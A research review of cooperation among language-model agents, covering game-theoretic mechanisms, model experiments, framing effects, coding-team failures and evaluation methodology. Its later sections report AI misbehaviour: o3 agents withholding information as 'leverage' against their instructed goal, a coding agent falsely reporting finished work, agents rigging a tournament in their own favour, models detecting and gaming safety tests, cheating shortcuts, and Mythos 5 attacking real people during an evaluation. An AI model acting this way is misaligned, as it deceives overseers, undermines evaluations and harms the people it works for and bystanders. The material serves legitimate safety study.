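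However, their agents saw only the last three rounds, and for agents with limited memory the researchers prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. Three rounds are still enough to deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector gains 1 immediately, then loses at least 1 in each of the next three rounds. The expected loss, weighting each round by the chance that it takes place, is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95.

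Reputation requires more information, because an agent that punishes a defector has a defection on its own record. Under the rule used in the proof, an agent cooperates only if all its current partners are in good standing, and it loses its own good standing only by defecting when they all are. To apply this rule, it has to know whom its partners faced earlier and what those players had done before that. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) similarly finds that, in its model of groups, players help only if all members have good reputations under every evolutionarily stable norm that sustains cooperation.

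A mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects | Other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both if the other player delegates too.

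A contract can go further and make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose it requires each player to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If only one cooperates, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Unlike a fine paid to an outsider, these payments do not reduce the players' total payoff.

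### Why the bad equilibria remain

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, because universal defection is still a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the repeated game, for example, the best reply to a partner who will always defect is to always defect too. A contract takes effect only if every player signs, so a player who expects another to refuse loses nothing by also refusing.

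Repeated play can also sustain unequal deals. The folk theorem for program games has a counterpart for repeated games with sufficiently patient players. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates, while the other defects in every third round. Over three rounds, the first gets 2 + 2 + 0 and the second gets 2 + 2 + 3, which average about 1.33 and 2.33 per round. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep both players in this arrangement. Players who want to cooperate in repeated games therefore face the same bargaining problem as players with readable programs.

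### What the six models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They instructed every agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. They tested every possible match-up three times, except under reputation, where partners changed constantly. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents chose one by vote.

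The table puts the average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Full reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
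| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the standard theory predicted behaviour well. Five of the six models defected nearly every time, even in the trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where an agent must reason about its counterpart to conclude that it should defect. The exception, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. In some cases it correctly identified the dominant action in its written reasoning and then randomised to stay unpredictable, so its cooperation was not necessarily goodwill.

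Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected without reasoning, so these results show that defection doesn't require it. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even these models on reasoning produced by other models. The instructions matter too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no goal, whereas an agent told to maximise its own points is following instructions when it defects. The baseline therefore shows that recent models can find the selfish action, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do for an owner who also cared about the other side.

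### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The theorem gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to another, because each can support full cooperation in all four games. But contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain on average, while full reputation recovered only 23%.

A plausible explanation is that the mechanisms differ in what an agent has to believe about others. Once everyone has signed a good contract, cooperating is the dominant action, so an agent doesn't need to predict what the others will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating to a good mediator is nearly as safe. Under repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to reward cooperation and punish defection. Under reputation, it has to expect the same of strangers, who must also interpret its record correctly. The agents' written reasoning fits this account. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions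 under reputation, the highest rate for any mechanism.

The trust game is an exception, because repetition did better there than contracts. A contract removes the need to predict the other side's action, but someone still has to work out the right payments, and this was hard in a game where the two players have different roles and temptations. Most models' proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium only 50% to 67% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents in a bargaining task also did poorly when their positions were asymmetric.

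The ranking almost reverses in Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. In this game, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to each player, and fear is the only obstacle to it. The agents averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 when they could see their partner's record. Contracts seem to have confused GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B, the two weakest models. The best mechanism therefore depends on whether greed or fear is the obstacle.

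### Reputation and the length of the game

Reputation failed partly because agents often defected in the first round, before any of them had a record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two Gemini versions defected at least half the time in that round. The agents then punished defectors heavily, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they did little to reward cooperation, and even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

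In theory, agents need the full history to tell justified punishment from cheating, but giving it to them lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23. The added information may have been too complicated to use, or the prompts may have presented it badly. Other evidence suggests that more history can lower payoffs. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's average payoff fell from a peak of 1.42 to 1.11 as its memory grew longer, while Llama 3.3 70B's stayed at 1.50.

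Language models may do no better if they assign the reputations themselves. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* finds that current models are too forgiving in this role to reliably prevent exploitation. It also finds that in some group games, the group ends in defection if too many players start with bad reputations.

The length of the game had a surprising effect too. A higher continuation probability makes the future more valuable, so it should strengthen the case for cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with reputation, Tewolde and colleagues found no such benefit:

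| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Partner's record only | Full reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

This is consistent with the theorem, which allows cooperation at all three values, but it runs against the incentive the proof relies on. The payoff measure may explain some of it. The experiment ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance that the game would have lasted that long, so a higher continuation probability gives later rounds more weight. If cooperation declines during play, raising that probability lowers the average even when agents' behaviour in each round stays the same. Chance may also play a part, since the figures for full reputation fall and then rise.

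### Selection among the models

In a plain Prisoner's Dilemma, competition drives out cooperators. To test whether mechanisms change this, Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to the payoffs they had recorded, so that more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones. Over 1,000 steps, average welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and reached 1.00 with mediation or contracts. They could not do the calculation for reputation, where results depended on a changing series of partners.

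Selection helped because the models that used a mechanism badly also earned less. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.87. As the weaker models disappeared, the remaining ones played with partners that could also cooperate. The gap between the mechanisms then almost vanished, which suggests that the original ranking partly reflects how well each one works with weak players.

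A model that did well in the original population could do badly after selection. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3 30B went from the second-highest payoff to the second-lowest. Contracts move points between players, so a model can gain at the expense of a generous partner. Claude averaged 0.85 in this game, less than the 1 that each player gets if all defect, and the researchers describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. But the margin of error on Claude's average was ±0.62. With only three runs per match-up, one model's result in one game can depend heavily on chance, so averages across models and games are more reliable.

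The calculation also covers only six models, none of which was built to exploit the others. The models did not learn or play again as the population changed. The calculation shows that cooperation would survive competition among these six, but new entrants could still exploit weaknesses that these models did not.

### Later models in one-shot and repeated games

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues found that the one-shot result held up in later models. They also measured how well similarity scores work as a mechanism. Scores based on two models' answers to questions about morality or personality recovered about 72% of the possible gain, while scores based on difficult exam questions recovered less than 2%, because the models answered those so differently.

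Kundu and colleagues rank the best of these scores alongside contracts and above mediation. This comparison favors the scores, because they were tested only in the Prisoner's Dilemma but compared with averages over all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition recovered 77% of the gain, mediation 83% and contracts 84%. The two studies also used different models.

Results vary much more in repeated games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games including a Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly ten rounds. Rational players should defect in every round of that game, by the same backward reasoning from the last round that undermines a reputation for carrying out threats.

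GPT-5 Nano behaved this way, cooperating only 1.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time overall and 56.9% of the time even in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Economists can explain Gemini's pattern as rational. If each player thinks the other might be a sincere cooperator, each does better by keeping up a cooperative reputation until near the end. The argument for constant defection fails once players are unsure of each other, as it does in the Traveler's Dilemma.

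These games showed no general trend towards defection. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across several generations of small OpenAI models, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Across Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 56.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot games, so a cooperation rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

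*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar differences in 20-round games against scripted partners. Some of the reasoning models tested (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) kept cooperating to the end, while others consistently defected in the last round. An opponent that knows which model it faces could exploit either habit.

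In another game, where cooperating is the dominant action, the newer models cooperated almost every time, but the older ones (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) did so less consistently. Some of the older models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore have had little to do with its payoffs.

Smaller models can still fail to respond to incentives as a rational player would. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people with small open models, playing with either a fixed partner or changing partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones, as expected if they cooperate partly to influence a partner's later choices. The Qwen model cooperated in every round of both conditions, and the Phi model cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Theorems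 about rational players don't reliably predict how such models behave, even when the models cooperate.

For more capable models, the goal an owner sets can matter more than the choice of model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated game. Claude 4.6's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, while its neutral ones always did. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 0.6% of the time, and its neutral ones 88%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time.

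### Mechanisms in simulated markets

Matrix games leave out much of what agents would meet in a real market. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) moves the comparison to a marketplace with several goods, adds sanctions and courts as mechanisms, and includes attackers that try to exploit the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a test in a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. This result agrees with the strong results for mediation in matrix games and suggests that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

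Agents that design their own institutions may also design them to their own advantage. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents set up a performance tournament and the losers stood down, but the eventual winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. The vote in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment gave some protection against this, because a one-sided contract was unlikely to win everyone's approval.

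The cost of the mechanisms could also change their ranking. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most comparisons ignore this cost. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, mediators were free and always did what they announced, and payments under a contract were automatic. Agents from different firms would need someone to provide and enforce these services. Repetition doesn't need a mediator or a court, so it may be the better choice when enforcement is expensive, even though it recovered less of the possible gain.

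## What decides the outcome when the payoffs do not?

Contracts, mediators and repeated play all work by giving each agent a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. But helping often leaves the helper's own payoff unchanged, as when one agent forwards a document that another needs. An agent that cares only about its own payoff is then indifferent to whether it helps, so its payoffs give no basis for predicting what it will do.

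*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a simulated workplace of this kind, in which ten agents work for a company for 20 rounds. They hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each starts with a different set. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 for every task it completes. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy.

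The researchers told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with the others. The best policy for that goal is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread among the agents over time.

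However, an agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so an agent that pursued its own revenue would have no direct reason to share or to withhold. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between the instructed goal and the individual payoffs the **instruction–utility gap**.

### Unwilling or unable?

A group may complete few tasks because its members withhold information, or because they fail to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. To separate these explanations, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the useful requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

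| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The o3 agents did nearly perfect work when the system answered for them, but completed very little when they depended on one another's answers. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, shared readily but were bad at asking for pieces and submitting tasks. The GPT-4.1 mini agents did badly at both.

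Moderate withholding can prevent many tasks from being completed because each task needs four pieces. The o3 agents answered about 60% of requests in the ordinary game. If each request succeeds independently with probability 0.6, all four pieces arrive in the same round only 13% of the time.

The agents' private notes suggest that o3 withheld information deliberately. About 39% of its notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that some information would be "a great bargaining chip", although nothing in the game required trading. Sharing only in return for something only delayed everyone's work here, although it can make sense when sharing leaves an agent worse off.

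The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is weaker. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, and only 0.1% of their notes contained such phrases. When requests were automatic, the response rate fell to 77% and output fell by about two thirds, although the change should have helped agents that were willing to share. The volume of requests may itself have disrupted their work. o3 may have been disrupted in a similar way, since it submitted only 45% of the tasks it had all the pieces for in the ordinary game, but 100% when the system handled the replies. Automating the replies prevents agents from withholding, but it also gives each agent less to do.

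### What instructions and small rewards changed

Yadav and colleagues then tried two remedies. For one, they spelled out the policy in three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. For the other, they paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. This bonus makes sharing the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own revenue.

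The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while the explicit instructions raised it to 63. For GPT-5 mini, the instructions helped more than the bonus. They raised its output from 79 tasks to 157, while the bonus raised it to 137. Neither remedy made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already did well.

These results show what helps each model, but they are less useful for diagnosing the original problem. The instructions tell agents both how to work and to answer requests, so they could correct either a lack of ability or a reluctance to share. This may be why they helped GPT-5 mini so much, although in the automation test it was able to do the work but reluctant to share. Agents may also have taken the bonus as a sign that the company valued sharing. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only 49% as many tasks as the program, so making the payoffs favour sharing was not enough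 to produce full cooperation.

The study's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. The clearest example is o3, which did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and a public ranking of general ability was only 0.16. With so few models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results show that ability did not guarantee cooperation, but they do not rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

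All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran each condition only five times per model. The agents in each group all ran on the same model, so the results do not show how one agent that withholds information would affect a group that shares. When groups grew from ten agents to 20, Claude Sonnet 4's output fell from 65% to 51% of what the program achieved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 79% to 73%.

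### The same game in different words

An agent that maximises fixed payoffs should make the same choice however a prompt describes the game. Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested this in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* with four games and five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, talks on environmental commitments, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each combination of game and setting 300 times per model.

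GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game. GPT-4 usually cooperated when mutual cooperation had a higher payoff than exploiting a cooperator, and defected otherwise. But in the chat between friends it always cooperated, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the researchers asked for its reasons, its answer cited the value of the friendship, although the prompt described a one-time event.

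A game theorist could reply that the setting changed the payoffs. If the agent cares about its friend, the points in the table no longer measure how well each outcome serves the agent's goals, and cooperating may be rational. This defends the theory but makes it harder to use, because an analyst who knows only the points can't tell which game the agent thinks it is playing.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, varied the wording of a choice while keeping even its consequences the same. They asked 82 models to choose between A and B in a life-or-death vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. In one version of the prompt, they stated directly that choosing A guarantees survival. In the other, they wrote that everyone survives if most people choose B, and that those who choose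 B die if most people choose A. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

Everyone survives if all choose A or all choose B, so the danger comes from a split vote. Suppose half of a large population read the first wording and half read the second. About 37% would choose B and die. Agents whose owners describe the same situation differently could therefore fail to coordinate even if they all use the same model.

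The size of the effect varied by developer. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to only 35%. Besides changing the tone, the second wording leaves a model to work out that choosing A is always safe, and the prompt allowed only a one-word answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from models missing an inference they would make if they could reason first. Since this was a single pair of prompts, other rewordings might have much smaller effects.

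### Language, scale and labels

The language a game is played in can also affect its outcome. In *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), agents played repeated games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, with native speakers correcting the translations. Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma differed between languages even when the payoffs and assigned personalities were the same.

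*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), a later study using the same software, found gaps of up to 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese in a public goods game. Which languages encourage cooperation is less clear, because the paper's main text reports that agents were most likely to follow a strategy of constant defection in Arabic, while its appendix reports that this was true of English. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites other evidence that wording effects can be as large as the differences between models. A ranking of models by cooperativeness may therefore change when researchers translate the test.

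Huynh and colleagues also multiplied all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1 or 10. This changes the gain from defecting but not which action is better, so it should not affect an agent that maximises its expected payoff. GPT-4o nevertheless acted more selfishly as the stakes shrank, while Mistral Large did so as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the smallest payoffs in Vietnamese and played as if to maximise its penalties. An agent's label also seemed to matter, as those named "Agent 1" defected more than those named "Agent 2".

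Changing how a game is described does not always change behaviour. When Buscemi and colleagues retold the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors who must hunt together, cooperation stayed about the same. The models also recognised the dilemma when asked about it. They may have cooperated because they have a general disposition to cooperate or because they knew the game, and the experiment could not tell which.

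### Sharing a limited resource

Payoffs can also leave the outcome open by allowing several equilibria. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as electricity. If requests exceed capacity, the system overloads. An agent gains a point if it makes a request and the system does not overload, or if it stays out and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

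In a system with three agents and a capacity of one, if one agent makes a request, it wins and the other two lose. If two make requests, the system overloads and only the agent that stayed out wins. Both outcomes are equilibria, because no agent can gain by changing its own choice. The total payoff is the same in both, so the agents have no collective reason in their payoffs to prefer the outcome without an overload. The operator of the power grid would strongly prefer to avoid the overload, but its losses are not included in those payoffs.

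The agents' instructions had a large effect on how often the system overloaded. When the prompt described every agent as cautious, the system overloaded in 25% of rounds. The rate was 70% for contrarian agents, 81% for agents that expected recent patterns to continue, and 89% for optimists. If each agent made a request at random with probability 1/3, which matches average demand to capacity, the rate would be 26%. With probability 1/2, which is an equilibrium for these payoffs, it would be 50%.

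Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overload the system because they reason alike, much as copies of a model can make the same choice when a task requires different ones. But a shared tendency to ask too often is enough to explain the optimists' result, even if the agents' choices are otherwise uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each made a request about 79% of the time would also overload the system in 89% of rounds.

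In groups of four with a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. The rate would be 31.25% if each agent decided by tossing a coin. The researchers acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' personalities and how they randomised. Some of the models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were several years old. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that greater ability makes overloads more likely.

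### Why teams with a common goal fail

A team can fail even when its members share a goal and have nothing to gain from holding back. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same software, one each. The features were compatible, but adding them often meant editing the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the results and tested both features.

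Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both features itself. On a set of 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Coding agents have improved quickly since these 2025 models, so the success rates may no longer be typical.

Letting the agents send messages did not significantly improve their success, so lack of communication was not the main problem. The messages did reduce conflicting edits, especially when an agent sent a plan at the start. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so their edits did not conflict but the combined code did not work.

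Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner could not check |
| Communication | 26% | An agent did not pass on information or answer a question |

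The most common cause of failure was that agents did not use information they had already received. Sending them more messages would not solve this, and neither would better memory if they did not act on what they remembered.

The broken promises have a different cause from commitment problems in game theory, though they look similar. In one case, an agent promised to add a check to the code and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged version. The agent gained nothing by breaking its promise. A fine for breaking promises would not help if the agent wrongly believes it has kept its word. Khatua and colleagues instead recommend promises that the partner can verify, such as ones that include the exact definition of a new function.

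The two studies of teamwork therefore found different problems. In the costless-sharing game, o3 often withheld information that other agents had asked for, and a small reward made it share more. The coding agents mostly tried to help but lost track of each other's work. A reward for sharing would have helped them little, because they were already sending plenty of messages.

Access to past information can also lower output. In a further test, Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. Output rose by 29% for o3-mini and more than doubled for GPT-4.1 mini, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that comparing revenues made some agents competitive, while stronger cooperators used the same information to coordinate. Because the test removed all three kinds of information at once, it cannot show which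 one mattered.

### Will the differences fade?

These differences might disappear as AI systems pursue their goals more consistently. A system that reliably works out which action best serves its goal should choose the same action whether or not the prompt is in French or calls it "Agent 1". If the differences do disappear, results about rational agents would describe AI systems more accurately as the technology improves.

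There is some evidence for this. In 2023, GPT-4's choices already depended more on the game and less on the story than GPT-3.5's did. Most recent models also defect in a plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when told to maximise their own points. Kundu and colleagues varied how much Gemini models reasoned. The models' cooperation with similar counterparts followed much the same pattern throughout, but the switch from defection to cooperation was sharper when they reasoned more.

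But recent models still respond to wording. Kundu and colleagues found in August 2026 that models cooperated less when the prompt emphasised differences, even though "80% similar" and "20% different" describe the same counterpart. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models often calculated the payoffs of a single turn and defected, even though the game continued. When the prompt emphasised long-term results, cooperation with generous opponents was more stable. This prompt affected a reasoning model more than a model without reasoning training. In this case the wording corrected a mistake about what the agent should maximise, so a model that avoided this mistake by itself might not need the reminder.

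Models can also differ from one another even when each is consistent. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, each with the structure of a simple game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Across 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%.

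Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were each nearly uniform in their own behavior across hundreds of stories, and their results barely changed when the researchers repeated the test on a sample. Both may be pursuing a goal consistently, but one seems to give much more weight to the joint outcome. Greater consistency would therefore make each model easier to predict without making the two more alike.

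The goal can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of these stories but defected nearly every time in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where it was told to maximise its own points. The stories changed both the setting and the instructions, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Stag Hunt has two equilibria, so even known, fixed goals do not determine what a player should do. In the Stag Hunt stories, Gemini 3 Flash chose the cooperative action 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 31%, although both come from Google. Better reasoning alone may not close such a gap, because each action is the best choice if the counterpart also chooses it.

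More consistent agents should therefore make fewer errors from misreading a payoff or missing an inference. Whether they would also share freely in the workplace game depends on their goal. If they all consistently maximised the company's revenue, as instructed, the large differences between models should disappear. If they instead maximised their own revenue, the payoffs would still not determine whether they shared. The o3 agents' notes about leverage and bargaining chips suggest that they were already planning ahead, but not in service of the goal they were given.

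## How can cooperation be tested so that the results hold for later systems?

Most of the experiments above measured whether particular models cooperated in particular games, and developers have since replaced many of those models. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments are unlikely to show how more advanced agents will behave. She proposes studying individual properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments even when doing so leaves them worse off, and how each property affects the outcome when agents interact.

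### Objections to testing with simple games

The classic games leave out most of what happens in a real negotiation, so their results are hard to generalise. Adding detail makes the results harder to interpret, even with better models, because an agent that does badly in a complicated setting may be reasoning poorly rather than unwilling to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues could not always tell which was the cause, even in their simple workplace game.

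Tilli also objects that agents respond to framing that has nothing to do with the game, and Kundu and colleagues still found this in the models they tested in August 2026. The games are also famous, so the models' training data probably includes discussions of them. A model that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be repeating a textbook answer, and might not cooperate in a dispute over a supply contract. Retelling the game as a new story only partly solves this, since models recognised the dilemma even when the story was about plane-crash survivors.

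Her objection that current agents are not very strategic is now the most dated. An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate by mistake. Researchers who take this for good behaviour will be falsely reassured, because a more capable successor may not make the same mistake. GPT-4o's cooperation in the CoopEval games was partly a mistake of this kind. But the other five models in that study played the plain games much as theory predicts, and Gemini 3 Pro's play in the ten-round game looked strategic too. The choices of such models are better evidence of their goals. However, a strategic agent may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it.

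### Agents that recognise a test

Tilli warned that simulated dilemmas are especially easy to recognise as tests when they look nothing like agents' normal work. Since then, models have become much more aware of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute described its recent tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

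An agent that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In each test, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

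A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found a larger effect from adding a single sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed the model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. In the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, as the work took only a couple of days. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence revealed that the model was being tested and also hinted at the test's purpose.

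None of these experiments measured cooperation between agents, but the same thing could happen in a social dilemma. A model has a reason to cooperate if it thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is testing its kindness, and a reason to defect if it thinks the game is testing its knowledge of game theory. Researchers therefore can't assume that test awareness makes agents look more cooperative than they are. They could estimate the effect by varying the stated purpose of the test in the prompt and measuring how much the cooperation rate changes.

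Readers can't correct audit results for test awareness unless they know in what direction and by how much it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits and found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

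An agent can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, researchers should not dismiss a destructive threat in a simulated negotiation just because the agent thought nobody would be hurt. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the agent recognised the test, since it may have behaved well because it was being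 tested.

### Measuring properties instead of whole interactions

In Tilli's alternative, researchers establish how a property of agents affects the outcomes of their interactions, and separately measure to what degree a given agent has that property. When a new model comes out, they only have to repeat the measurement, as long as the link between the property and the outcomes still holds.

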